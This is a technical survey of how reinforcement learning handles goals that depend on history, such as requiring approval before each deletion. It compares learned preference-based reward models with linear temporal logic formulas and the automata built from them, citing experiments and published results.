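# Learned preference models and formal temporal specifications for history-dependent goals

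## Goals that depend on what happened earlier

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. In the usual mathematical formulation, the reward for a step depends only on that step. Many ordinary goals also depend on what happened earlier. For example, deleting a file is fine only if the owner agreed to it first, but the deletion itself looks the same either way.

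Researchers have two main ways of giving an agent a goal that depends on what happened earlier. They can show people whole runs of behaviour, ask which run is better, and train a model to reproduce the answers. Or they can write the goal in a formal language, either as a formula of temporal logic (a logic with operators such as "always" and "until") or as a finite automaton (a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence of events and classifies it). Both approaches start from the same model of an agent and have to fill the same gap in it.

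### The standard model and its assumption

The model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) defines with five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a table of transition probabilities, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent observes the current state s and takes an action x. The environment then moves to a next state s′, with a probability that depends only on s and x, and returns the reward R(s, x, s′).

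A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that the agent passes through. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t, so later rewards count for less unless γ is 1. The agent seeks a policy with the highest expected return.

"Markov" means that the current step contains all the information that matters. A Markov reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state. Ding notes that when rewards and transitions are both Markov and do not change over time, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. The agent can then ignore its history, which helps because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

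In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) argued that the Markov assumption is often inappropriate, especially for rewards, since people frequently want to reward behaviour that extends over time. They studied decision processes with non-Markovian rewards, which keep the MDP's states, actions and transition probabilities but let the reward depend on the whole trajectory so far instead of a single step. In the notation of *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025), the reward function is R : (S × A)* → ℝ, where S and A are the sets of states and actions and the star means "any finite sequence of".

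*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. An agent moves around a 12 by 9 grid and earns a reward of 1 for visiting the coffee machine and then the office. The state is the agent's position. Suppose the agent starts one square to the right of the coffee machine and two squares above the office. If it steps left to the machine, steps back and then goes down to the office, it earns 1. If it goes straight down, it earns 0 even though it makes the same last move into the same square, so no function of position can produce both rewards.

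### The deletion example

An agent tidies up a storage system. Each step produces exactly one event: a person approves a deletion (a), the agent deletes something (d), or anything else happens (o). Each deletion needs an approval given since the previous deletion, so two approvals in a row still cover only one deletion. The sequences "a, d" and "a, o, o, d" are acceptable, but "d, a" and "a, d, d" are not.

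No undiscounted reward r on single events can express this rule, because the total is the same whether asking comes before or after deletion. The sequence "a, d" earns r(a) + r(d), and the sequence "d, a" earns r(d) + r(a). Making r(d) very negative does not help, because it penalises approved deletions just as much.

Discounting looks like a way out. With γ below 1, the first sequence beats the second by (1 − γ)(r(a) − r(d)), which is positive as long as an approval earns more than a deletion. But this only rewards the agent for getting approvals early and deletions late, which isn't the rule, and four longer sequences expose the difference:

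| Sequence | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | a | d | a | d |
| Acceptable | o | a | d | o |
| Unacceptable | o | d | a | o |
| Unacceptable | a | a | d | d |

In every column, the two acceptable sequences contain the same pair of events as the two unacceptable ones. The returns of the acceptable pair therefore have the same sum as the returns of the unacceptable pair, for any r and γ. If both acceptable sequences had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the sums would differ. So no discounted reward on single events can rank all acceptable sequences above all unacceptable ones, even among sequences of equal length.

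A reward that depends only on the last few events can't enforce a rule that approval must come before deletion. Suppose the reward depends on adjacent pairs of events, where a is an approval, d is a deletion and o is any other event. The sequences "o, a, o, d, o" and "o, d, o, a, o" both contain the pairs o–a, a–o, o–d and d–o once each, so they get the same undiscounted total, although only the first is acceptable. With a longer window, lengthening each run of o's produces the same tie. An approval can stay valid for an arbitrarily long time, but a fixed-length window eventually stops including it.

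### Adding memory to the state

The agent doesn't need the whole history, though. To apply the deletion rule it needs one fact about the past, which takes one of three values: there is no live approval, there is a live approval, or the agent has already broken the rule. Each event updates the value as follows, starting from "no live approval":

| Memory before | after a | after d | after o |
|---|---|---|---|
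| No live approval | Live approval | Rule broken | No live approval |
| Live approval | Live approval | No live approval | Live approval |
| Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken |

Suppose the reward is −1 on the step where the memory first becomes "rule broken" and 0 on every other step. This reward depends only on the current memory value and the current event, so it is Markov again if the state includes the memory. On "a, d", the memory changes to "live approval" and then back to "no live approval", so the total reward is 0. On "d, a", it changes to "rule broken" and stays there, so the total is −1. This reward also scores the four sequences in the earlier table correctly.

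(Two details of this reward matter in practice. An agent that never deletes anything also scores 0, so a working system would need some further reward for useful deletions. And the third memory value is there because the penalty comes only once. A designer who wanted to charge −1 for *every* unapproved deletion could drop "rule broken" and keep just the other two values. How much memory a goal needs depends on the reward that someone wants to define on it.)

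The same remedy works well beyond this example. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) describes it in three parts: a finite set of memory values, an initial value, and an update function that takes the old value, the action and the next state and returns the new value. Each state of the new process is a (state, memory) pair. The environment behaves as before, and the update function sets the memory after each transition.

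Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, give a minimal example of a reward that depends on history. A process has two states, and the agent earns a reward only the first time it reaches the second state. Adding one bit that records whether the agent has already been there turns the process into an ordinary MDP with four states. They count such an enlarged MDP as equivalent to the original process when each trajectory of one corresponds to a trajectory of the other, with the same probabilities and the same reward at every step.

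If the enlarged MDP is equivalent to the original problem, a policy for the enlarged MDP translates into a policy for the original with the same value. In *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, Rens and Raskin (2020) state that when a finite automaton produces the rewards, every strategy has the same expected value in the original process as in the process combined with the automaton, so an agent can act optimally with finite memory. Standard algorithms then apply without modification.

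Adding memory enlarges the state space. Three memory values turn a thousand environment states into as many as three thousand, which requires little extra computation. Storing the entire history would make any reward Markov, but then no state would ever recur within a run, and the agent could hardly learn from one situation how to act in the next. A well-designed memory keeps only the distinctions that affect the reward. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove observed in 1996 that people often find it difficult to construct such a state space by hand, and they offered an algorithm that builds one from temporal logic formulas.

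### Other goals of this kind

The closest example to the deletion rule in the literature comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019), where an agent earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone requested it earlier and the agent has not yet served it. The deletion rule has the same structure, with approval in place of the request and deletion in place of serving. In both cases, one event grants permission and another uses it up.

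Ordered procedures are another common kind of history-dependent goal. Rens and Raskin mention the emergency shutdown of a nuclear power plant, where operators must follow a specific sequence to avoid a disaster, and legal processes that require documents in a particular order. The memory needed is a record of how far the procedure has got. Patrolling needs much the same record, except that it returns to the first step after the last. Thiébaux and colleagues imagine a care robot that earns rewards for repeatedly visiting all the rooms of a ward in a given order, so it has to remember which room comes next. They also want the robot to ensure that a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. This goal also requires a clock, which takes more memory, but the memory is still finite if time moves in discrete steps.

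Fairness over time is harder. Alamdari and colleagues compare two plans for sending 80,000 doses of vaccine to two countries in four monthly shipments. Under the first plan, country A gets 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and country B gets the same in the last two. Under the second, each country gets 10,000 doses every month. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses in total, so judging only the final allocation would miss that country B spends two months without vaccine under the first plan. To judge fairness along the way, the agent has to keep a running count for each country, which can grow without limit if the process never ends.

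No finite memory is therefore enough for exact fairness of this sort. Alamdari and colleagues study the function that measures how well each party has done so far. They prove that a finite memory can make this function Markov if and only if the function takes finitely many values and the histories leading to each value form a regular language, meaning a set of sequences that a finite automaton can recognise. The deletion rule meets both conditions, since it has two verdicts and the table above is the automaton. An unbounded tally fails the first condition. If the process has a known end, the tally stays finite, though it can still be very large.

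Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, calculate how large the memory of past benefits must be. Suppose each person can receive up to one unit of benefit per step and the agent rounds its totals to whole units. After 100 steps, their bound requires at least 100 memory values per person, so the combined memory for five people has at least 100⁵, or ten billion, possible values. They shrink it by multiplying each old total by a factor below 1 before adding the new benefit. With a factor of 0.9, no total can exceed 10, however long the process runs, and the same rounding gives about 10⁵ combinations. This makes learning tractable by changing the goal, since an old injustice now gradually stops counting. Kumar and Yeoh defend the change by arguing that people's own fairness judgments discount distant events. That seems reasonable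 for doughnuts, but less obviously so for something like access to healthcare, where they acknowledge that historical disparities matter.

### Who supplies the memory

The mathematics of history-dependent goals works fairly well once someone has the right memory and a reward defined on it. How to obtain the memory and the reward is still an open question.

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, propose learning the memory that a history-dependent reward requires, because it is typically not known in advance. They assume that a person watching a trajectory keeps a hidden state h that each step updates, and that the person's reward for a step depends on h as well as on the state and action. A neural network then estimates the update rule, the starting value of h and the reward function together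 from judgments of whole trajectories. When the judgments are comparisons, researchers usually link them to scores through the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring one trajectory a logistic function of the difference in scores.

Early and colleagues allow two readings of h. It may be a fact about the world that the person noticed but the state omits, such as whether the agent has picked up a key, or a fact about the person, such as a mood or a bias in how people remember a sequence. A learner that fits the judgments well has no built-in way to distinguish these two kinds of fact. An employer who wants deletions approved presumably cares only about the first kind.

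Alternatively, a person can write the rule as a temporal formula or as a reward machine, a finite automaton that emits a reward at each transition. The written rule determines what is remembered about earlier events, and no one's mood affects the result. But the author has to know the rule and choose in advance which events it mentions.

An experiment by Alamdari and colleagues gives some early evidence on how the two compare, although it involves no human judgments. A simulated shop bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps, and the agent decides which of five customers gets it. Some agents had memories that the researchers designed, such as the exact count for each customer. Another used a recurrent neural network, which had to learn what to remember. The network did better than some of the designed memories, so designing the memory by hand doesn't guarantee good results. The best agent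 used the exact counts, but a second agent with the same counts did worse, so the memory alone doesn't explain the best agent's result. The best agent also had many extra training examples. Because the researchers knew the rule for updating the counts, they could take each real step and compute what would have followed from other counts, without running more simulations.

An author can write out the three-value table for the deletion rule in a few minutes. A learner has to infer from verdicts such as "a, o, d is better than d, o, a" that an approval still counts after the step in which it occurs, and that a deletion uses it up.

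## Learning a reward model with memory from comparisons

To learn a rule from verdicts like these, a program needs a way to turn people's choices into rewards. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed the method that most later work builds on in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of short clips of agents' behaviour and chose the better one, and a neural network learned to score behaviour to match their choices. The agents trained on these scores, without access to the tasks' own rewards, to play Atari games and control simulated robots.

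This first reward model had little or no memory, so it couldn't represent the deletion rule. Later researchers mostly kept the procedure and changed the reward model.

### From choices to rewards

Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts while an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the predicted reward. The system cuts segments of one to two seconds from the agent's trajectories and shows them in pairs to a person, who picks one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The reward model keeps training on all the choices so far.

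The Bradley–Terry model connects the choices to the scores. Let r̂(s, x) be the predicted reward for taking action x in state s, and let S(A) be the sum of these rewards over segment A. The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A ≻ B) = exp S(A) / (exp S(A) + exp S(B)).

Only the difference between the two sums matters. If they are equal, the prediction is 50%. If A leads by 1 it is 73%, and if A leads by 3 it is 95%. Training adjusts r̂ to minimise the cross-entropy loss

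L = −Σ [μ log P(A ≻ B) + (1 − μ) log P(B ≻ A)],

where the sum runs over all comparisons and μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and ½ for a tie. A choice to which the model gave a probability of 95% adds only 0.05 to the loss, and a choice to which it gave 50% adds 0.69.

Christiano and colleagues adjusted this basic method by averaging several reward models and asking people about the pairs on which those models disagreed most. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human raters make some mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

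Agents trained with 700 comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. Results were more mixed on the Atari games, which took 5,500 human comparisons each. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, so each task required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in less than an hour.

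The comparisons have to continue while the agent learns. When the researchers collected them only at the start of training, one agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The deletion example has the same problem, because an untrained agent may rarely delete twice after one approval, and early comparisons would then contain little evidence about whether an approval covers a second deletion.

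ChatGPT made the same pipeline famous. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the version for language models. Developers train a model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to people's preferences between responses, and then optimise the language model against the reward model. The pipeline is now one stage of a longer training process, and Lambert associates it mainly with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

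### Why the basic version can't learn the deletion rule

A reward model that scores each event separately gives "approval, then deletion" the same total as "deletion, then approval", so it predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first order. Even if ten thousand people all prefer approval first, the prediction stays at 50% and each of their answers adds 0.69 to the loss.

Other comparisons can do harm. If people prefer "o, o" to "o, d" because nobody approved the deletion, training lowers r̂(d), which also lowers the score of every approved deletion.

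Christiano and colleagues did give their Atari reward model a short memory, since it scored each step from the last four observations. That is useful for seeing which way a ball is moving, but an approval from five steps ago is already out of view. In a footnote, they suggested a recurrent neural network for rewards that depend on the whole sequence of observations. (A recurrent network updates an internal memory at each step.)

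With the right memory, the Bradley–Terry model can represent this preference. Suppose breaking the rule lowers the score by w, so "a, d" scores 0 and "d, a" scores −w. If people choose "a, d" 95% of the time, the best fit is w ≈ 2.9. If they choose it every time, a larger w always fits better, so w has no finite best value unless the size of the scores is limited. The fitted penalty therefore measures how consistently people choose "a, d", not how much damage an unapproved deletion does.

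### Learning the memory together with the reward

The hidden state h that Early and colleagues proposed lets a reward model learn what to remember. With δ as the rule that updates h, the return of a trajectory is

G = Σ R(s_t, x_t, h_{t+1}), where h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, x_t).

For the deletion rule, h could be the three-value memory and δ its update table.

In their experiments, a synthetic oracle (a program with access to the true reward) labelled each training trajectory with its exact return, and the networks minimised the squared error of their predictions. The experiments used no people or comparisons. An exact return contains much more information than a choice between two clips, so the results show that networks can learn such a memory under favourable conditions.

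All the models with memory used an LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps and forgets. The simplest variant reads the whole trajectory and predicts the return from its final hidden state. The reward for each step is then the predicted return up to that step minus the predicted return up to the previous one. Another variant outputs a reward at every step and adds these up to get the return, so training adjusts the step rewards directly. A refinement of this variant also feeds the current state and action into the layer that computes the reward, so the hidden state only has to store information about the past.

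The researchers tested these models on five tasks. In four of them, an agent moves around a two-dimensional space towards a treasure zone, and the state contains only its position:

- **Timer:** the treasure costs 1 per step for the first 50 steps and pays 1 per step afterwards.
- **Moving:** the treasure zone slides left and right.
- **Key:** the treasure pays only if the agent has already visited another zone to collect a key.
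- **Charger:** the treasure pays more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone.
- **Lunar Lander:** a spacecraft has to spend 50 steps on a landing pad, then take off again and hover.

The Key task is the closest to the deletion rule, although the agent never uses up its key. These are the mean squared errors on new trajectories for that task:

| Model | Error in return | Error in step reward |
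|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| LSTM, return from final hidden state | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| LSTM, reward at each step | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| LSTM, reward at each step, with direct input | 0.391 | 0.001 |

Memory reduces the error in the predicted return by a factor of about 16 to 22. But the LSTM that best predicts the return is hardly better than the memoryless model at predicting the rewards for single steps, which are what the agent learns from.

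Early and colleagues trained agents on the rewards from these models and, at each step, showed them the model's hidden state h alongside the ordinary state, which makes the reward Markov again. Agents that had the true reward but no memory did poorly. The stepwise LSTM with direct input produced the best agents. On Timer and Lunar Lander, its agents beat those that had the true rewards and the true hidden information. The researchers suggest that the learned memory was easier for an agent to use.

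To imitate labelling mistakes, they swapped return labels between trajectories on the four navigation tasks. Except for the step reward on Timer, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before the LSTM with direct input did as badly as the memoryless model with perfect labels. This is encouraging, but people's mistakes are rarely random. If reviewers regularly forget an approval from early in a long clip, their labels will be consistently wrong and the model will learn the wrong rule.

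The researchers also limited h to two numbers because they knew two were enough for these tasks. A designer who didn't know the goal wouldn't have known this. In the Key task, the learned values of h formed separate groups depending on whether the agent had the key, which is the kind of structure that methods for extracting automata are designed to find.

### Preference Transformer

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, applied the idea to real human comparisons. They kept the Bradley–Terry formula but changed the score of a segment to

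S(A) = Σ w_t · r̂_t,

where the reward r̂_t depends on everything in the segment up to step t, and the weight w_t depends on the whole segment. If every weight is 1 and the rewards ignore the past, this is the original model again.

The weights reflect the idea that a few striking moments dominate people's judgments. In a long clip with one unapproved deletion, a reviewer may hardly care about the other steps. A transformer, a network that learns how strongly each part of a sequence should influence the others, computes both r̂_t and the weights. Its first layers use only the steps up to t, so r̂_t can't depend on later events. The last layer uses the whole segment to set the weights.

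The researchers compared this model with a memoryless reward model and with an LSTM based on the design of Early and colleagues, all trained on the same human comparisons. Each task took between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, which meant at most ten minutes of human time for most tasks and one to two hours for the rest. Kim and colleagues did the labelling themselves, so these were expert judgments from people who knew the tasks well. They then trained agents on fixed sets of recorded behaviour, with these average results:

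| Tasks | No memory | LSTM | Preference Transformer | True task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation (score) | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Locomotion (score) | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm (% success) | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

Preference Transformer had the highest average of the three learned models on 9 of the 12 tasks. It's hard to tell how much of this advantage comes from memory, because the LSTM also had memory yet did worse than the memoryless model on the robot arm tasks and on both of the larger mazes. Preference Transformer differs from the LSTM in both its architecture and its weights, and these results don't separate the effects of the two.

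A double backflip gives clearer evidence that memory helps, since the reward has to depend on how many times the robot has rotated during a jump. With 300 comparisons, a simulated robot learned the move with a reward from Preference Transformer but not with a memoryless reward.

Kim and colleagues also compared their own choices with those of a program that always prefers the segment with the higher task reward. The choices often differed, partly because the program ignored context such as the agent's direction. The two simpler models also did better on some easy tasks with the program's labels than with human ones. These findings are a reason for caution about results based only on synthetic labels, including those of Early and colleagues.

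As it stands, the method has three gaps for a goal like the deletion rule:

- The reward model sees only a fixed number of recent steps when it scores the agent's behaviour. An approval from before that window has no effect, whereas an LSTM can in principle carry it forward indefinitely.
- In the main experiments, the agent's policy depended only on the current state. An agent like that can't tell whether it has a live approval, even if its reward depends on having one.
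- The agent learns from r̂_t without the weights, so it maximises a different total from the one that training fitted to people's choices.

The second gap is easy to close by giving the policy a memory too, as Early and colleagues did.

### Larger groups of people, and disagreement

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with crowdsourced labels from 100 people for locomotion and maze tasks and 10 people for robot arm tasks. A memoryless reward model averaged 60.7 on locomotion, 25.6 on mazes and 62.7% on the robot arm. PrefMMT, a more recent transformer that processes states and actions in separate streams before combining them, averaged 77.4, 48.6 and 73.4%. So the advantage of sequence models doesn't depend on researchers doing the labelling.

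The transformer did better on 12 of the 13 tasks. The exception was closing a window, where the memoryless model scored 75.4% and PrefMMT 74.4%, a difference within the variation between runs. Yuan and colleagues point out that this movement always follows the same sequence, so the history adds little.

*PrefMoE* mainly addresses disagreement among the people who provide the labels. They judge by different standards, and a single reward model averages those standards. *PrefMoE* uses four scoring modules, called experts, and a router that sets how much each one contributes for a given trajectory. This raised the locomotion average from 77.4 to 84.3, but there was almost no gain with labels from only 10 people. When the researchers flipped an extra 30% of the labels, *PrefMoE* kept 88% of its original score, compared with 74% for PrefMMT.

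However, the router takes only the trajectory as input, so *PrefMoE* can't represent disagreement between people about the same behaviour, even though it can apply different standards to different kinds of behaviour. Suppose one manager thinks an approval covers a single deletion and another thinks it covers a whole batch. They will give opposite answers about the same pair of clips, but *PrefMoE* has to predict one probability for both managers.

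*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) identifies a related limit of the Bradley–Terry model. If a majority prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, no assignment of scores can match all three choices, because scores always produce a ranking. Adding memory to the reward model doesn't help, because the model still gives each trajectory one score.

Another recent idea is to collect more information with each choice. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people record why they preferred a clip, and the reward model learns to predict the reason as well as the choice. In the deletion example, with a reason such as "no approval", the learner would not have to work out which of many differences mattered. The learner would still need a memory to connect the deletion with the missing approval. *RLAF* (2025) generates the comparisons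 from an automaton instead of collecting them from people.

### How people compare segments

The Bradley–Terry formula converts a difference in scores into a choice probability, but it doesn't define the score. Most researchers assume that people score a segment by adding up its rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argued in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that this is often wrong. Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the destination, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both total −2, but most people would presumably prefer the first.

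Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge by regret, meaning how far the actions fall short of the best available ones:

regret(A) = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, x_t)].

V*(s) is the highest expected return from state s, and Q*(s, x) is the highest expected return after taking action x there. An optimal action adds no regret, so the clip with steps towards the destination has a regret of zero. Someone who judges by regret objects to buying a lottery ticket that is a bad bet, even if the ticket wins and gives the clip a high summed reward.

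To test the idea, the researchers taught people the rules and payoffs of a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid, then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The regret model predicted these choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Neither model predicted people well, in part because each tie adds a loss of at least 0.69. When the researchers learned rewards from the data, both models always led to near-optimal behaviour with large training sets, but the regret model did so more often with small ones.

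Another problem with summed reward is that adding the same constant to the reward for every step doesn't affect comparisons between segments of equal length, so no amount of data can determine the constant. Yet the constant can change what the agent should do. In the vehicle example, a reward of +1 per step fits the same choices as −1, but an agent that earns +1 per step will avoid its destination forever. Christiano and colleagues prevented this by removing all episodes of variable length from their tasks. Knox and colleagues proved that with unlimited data, regret-based choices do determine which policies are optimal.

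The regret model makes the demanding assumption that people can recognise good decisions. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a person who wrongly believes that an agent leaving the left edge of a grid will reappear on the right, next to a treasure. The person therefore prefers a clip in which the agent moves left. If a learner has a correct model of the grid, without wraparound, and assumes that the person shares it, the learner will infer that the left edge is valuable in itself.

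Their alternative scores a segment as Σ r(s_t, x_t) + V(s_T), where V is the person's own estimate of what will follow the final state s_T. If this estimate is wrong, the error goes into V, and the learned reward r can still be right. They prove this for people whose preferences between segments match their preferences between the futures they expect. The model also recovers suitable rewards if people just add up the rewards in a segment, since V can then be zero. *SP3O* (2026) uses another compromise between summed reward and regret, and learns a policy from comparisons without fitting a reward model.

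The difference matters for the deletion rule. Neither "o, a" nor "o, o" contains a deletion, so a penalty for breaking the rule gives both a total of 0. But a person who looks ahead may prefer "o, a", because the agent now has permission to delete something. A learner that assumes summed reward can explain this choice only by giving the approval a reward. If it gives every approval the same reward, the agent may keep asking for approvals it doesn't need. With Marklund and Van Roy's score, the learner can instead assign a higher V to ending with a live approval, as long as V depends on the memory as well as the state. Comparing "a, a" with "o, a" would help distinguish these explanations. Both end with a live approval, so someone who values approvals only for what they permit should be indifferent.

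### Changing how people answer

Researchers can try to get people to choose in the way that a preference model assumes, instead of looking for a better model of their choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this, mostly in the same kind of delivery game. They were trying to change how people expressed what they wanted, without changing what they wanted.

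In an experiment with about 40 people in each group, showing people the summed reward or the regret of each segment moved their answers clearly towards the preference model based on that quantity. The method isn't practical, because anyone who can calculate these numbers already knows the reward.

The researchers then taught people to calculate either summed reward or regret, with 10 people per group, and both kinds of training also shifted people's answers. But the rewards learned from the group trained on summed reward led to worse behaviour than those learned from an untrained group, which the researchers attribute to the limits of what summed reward can determine. When people had to apply their training to a new game, only those trained on summed reward still showed a shift, probably because calculating regret in an unfamiliar setting was too tiring. Even so, the regret model fitted untrained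 people's answers in the new game better than the summed-reward model fitted trained people's answers.

The simplest method was to change the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", as did the other two groups of nine people. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small but statistically significant shift towards summed reward. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced a shift towards regret that wasn't significant. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question designed to make people think about expected outcomes significantly shifted their answers towards regret instead.

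These groups were small, and the rewards in the games depended only on the current step, so the experiments don't show how people judge behaviour whose value depends on an earlier event. The wording of the question could matter at least as much for such behaviour. Suppose an agent deletes a file without approval, but everyone wanted the file gone. A reviewer might prefer that run when asked which outcome is better, and reject it when asked which agent behaved properly. Only the second answer helps a reward model learn that deletion requires approval.

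## Turning a temporal formula or automaton into an objective

When a designer writes a goal as a temporal formula, a program can check any trajectory against it without inferring what a reviewer had in mind. But a reinforcement learning agent needs rewards, and a formula is only true or false of a whole sequence. So researchers usually turn the formula into an automaton, run it alongside the environment, and attach rewards to its transitions.

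### Linear temporal logic

Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) to computer science in the 1970s. Its formulas start from atomic propositions, which are true or false at each step. The deletion example has three: a (an approval), d (a deletion) and o (any other event), and exactly one of them is true at each step. Formulas combine propositions with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and with operators that refer to other steps. Lidell and Piterman (2026), in *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA*, define the main ones as follows:

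| Operator | Name | True at step t if |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ is true at step t + 1 |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at t or some later step, and φ is true at every step from t until then |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at t or some later step |
| G φ | always | φ is true at t and at every later step |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ is true, or φ is true from t onwards forever |
| Y φ | yesterday | t is not the first step, and φ was true at t − 1 |
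| φ S ψ | since | ψ was true at t or some earlier step, and φ has been true at every step after that, up to and including t |

A sequence satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step. The past operators Y and S can make a formula exponentially shorter, but they don't increase the range of sets of sequences that LTL can describe.

Standard LTL describes infinite sequences. LTLf applies the same formulas to finite ones, and De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* shows that some of them change meaning. On an infinite sequence, GF d means that deletions never stop, but on a finite one it means only that the last event is a deletion, because no step follows the last one.

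At the last step, X φ ("next φ") is false for every φ, since there is no next step. LTLf therefore has a second operator, weak next, which means "if there is a next step, φ is true at it".

### The deletion rule as a formula

With past operators, the rule that each deletion needs an approval given since the last deletion is

G(d → Y(¬d S a)).

The inner part, ¬d S a, is true when there is a live approval, meaning that someone has given an approval and no deletion has followed it. The whole formula requires a live approval one step before every deletion. Without Y, the formula would ban all deletions, because it would require a live approval at the moment of deletion, when ¬d is false.

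With future operators, the rule is

(¬d W a) ∧ G(d → X(¬d W a)).

The first half of the formula forbids deletions before the first approval. After each deletion, the second half forbids another until a new approval arrives. Both halves use W instead of U because an approval may never come, which is fine as long as the agent doesn't delete anything. On finite sequences, X has to be weak next. Otherwise "a, d" would break the rule just because nothing follows the deletion.

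These two formulas agree only because each step contains exactly one event. If an approval and a deletion could both happen at the first step, the past version would reject the sequence and the future version would accept it. A designer who allows simultaneous events has to decide whether to accept such a sequence.

A published example shows how easily the future version goes wrong. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, consider a passenger who must buy a new ticket before each bus ride. Their past formula has exactly the form of the deletion formula. Their future formula appears to be missing a "not": as printed, it requires the passenger to ride the bus at every step until they buy a ticket. It also uses the ordinary "next", so it would reject a sequence that ends with a properly paid ride. (People also misread formulas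 that are correct.)

### Building the automaton

One way to build an automaton from a formula is to read one event at a time and rewrite the formula into what the rest of the sequence must still satisfy. Lidell and Piterman's translation works this way.

Take the future version of the deletion rule, and let R stand for its second half, G(d → X(¬d W a)). At the start, the remaining requirement is (¬d W a) ∧ R. Reading o leaves it unchanged. Reading a satisfies the first half, so only R remains. Reading d makes the first half false, and nothing later can repair that. If only R remains, a deletion brings back ¬d W a, which restores the starting requirement. Only three different requirements ever appear, and they become the states of the automaton:

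| State | Remaining requirement | after a | after d | after o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No live approval | (¬d W a) ∧ R | Live approval | Rule broken | No live approval |
| Live approval | R | Live approval | No live approval | Live approval |
| Rule broken | false | Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken |

The automaton accepts a finite sequence if the sequence leaves it in either of the first two states. It has the same transitions as a hand-written memory for this rule, but a program can derive it from the formula.

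The past version gives the same automaton. The formula ¬d S a is true now if a is true now, or if d is false now and the formula was true one step ago. So one bit is enough to record whether there is a live approval, and a second can record whether the agent has kept the rule so far. Two bits have four combinations, but the first bit no longer matters once the rule is broken, so only three states are needed.

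For larger formulas, the choice of operators can greatly affect the size of the automaton. De Giacomo and colleagues show that the automaton for a past-only formula is at most exponentially larger than the formula, while for a future-only formula it can be doubly exponentially larger. Ignoring constants, a formula of size 5 could need 2⁵ = 32 states in the first case and 2³² states, over four billion, in the second. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) notes that past-only and future-only formulas can describe the same finite sequences, but converting one into the other can make the formula vastly longer, so a designer who wants the smaller bound has to write the rule with past operators from the start.

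### From the automaton to behaviour

A labelling function converts the environment's raw states and actions into the events that the automaton reads. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a function L(s, x, s′) that returns the set of propositions that are true when action x takes the environment from state s to s′. For the storage agent, it might return d when the log shows a delete command, and a when the owner clicks an "approve" button. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) describes the labelling function as an interface that separates the objective from the environment. The same deletion automaton could apply to an email archive or a database, with a different labelling function for each.

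The labels have to be right, though. In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) criticise the common assumption that they always are, and use Bayes' rule to calculate how much an agent should trust each one. Suppose real approvals occur on 1% of steps, and a detector catches 95% of them but also gives a false alarm on 5% of other steps. Then only about 16% of reported approvals are real. Their agent therefore keeps a probability for each automaton state instead of assuming it knows the current one.

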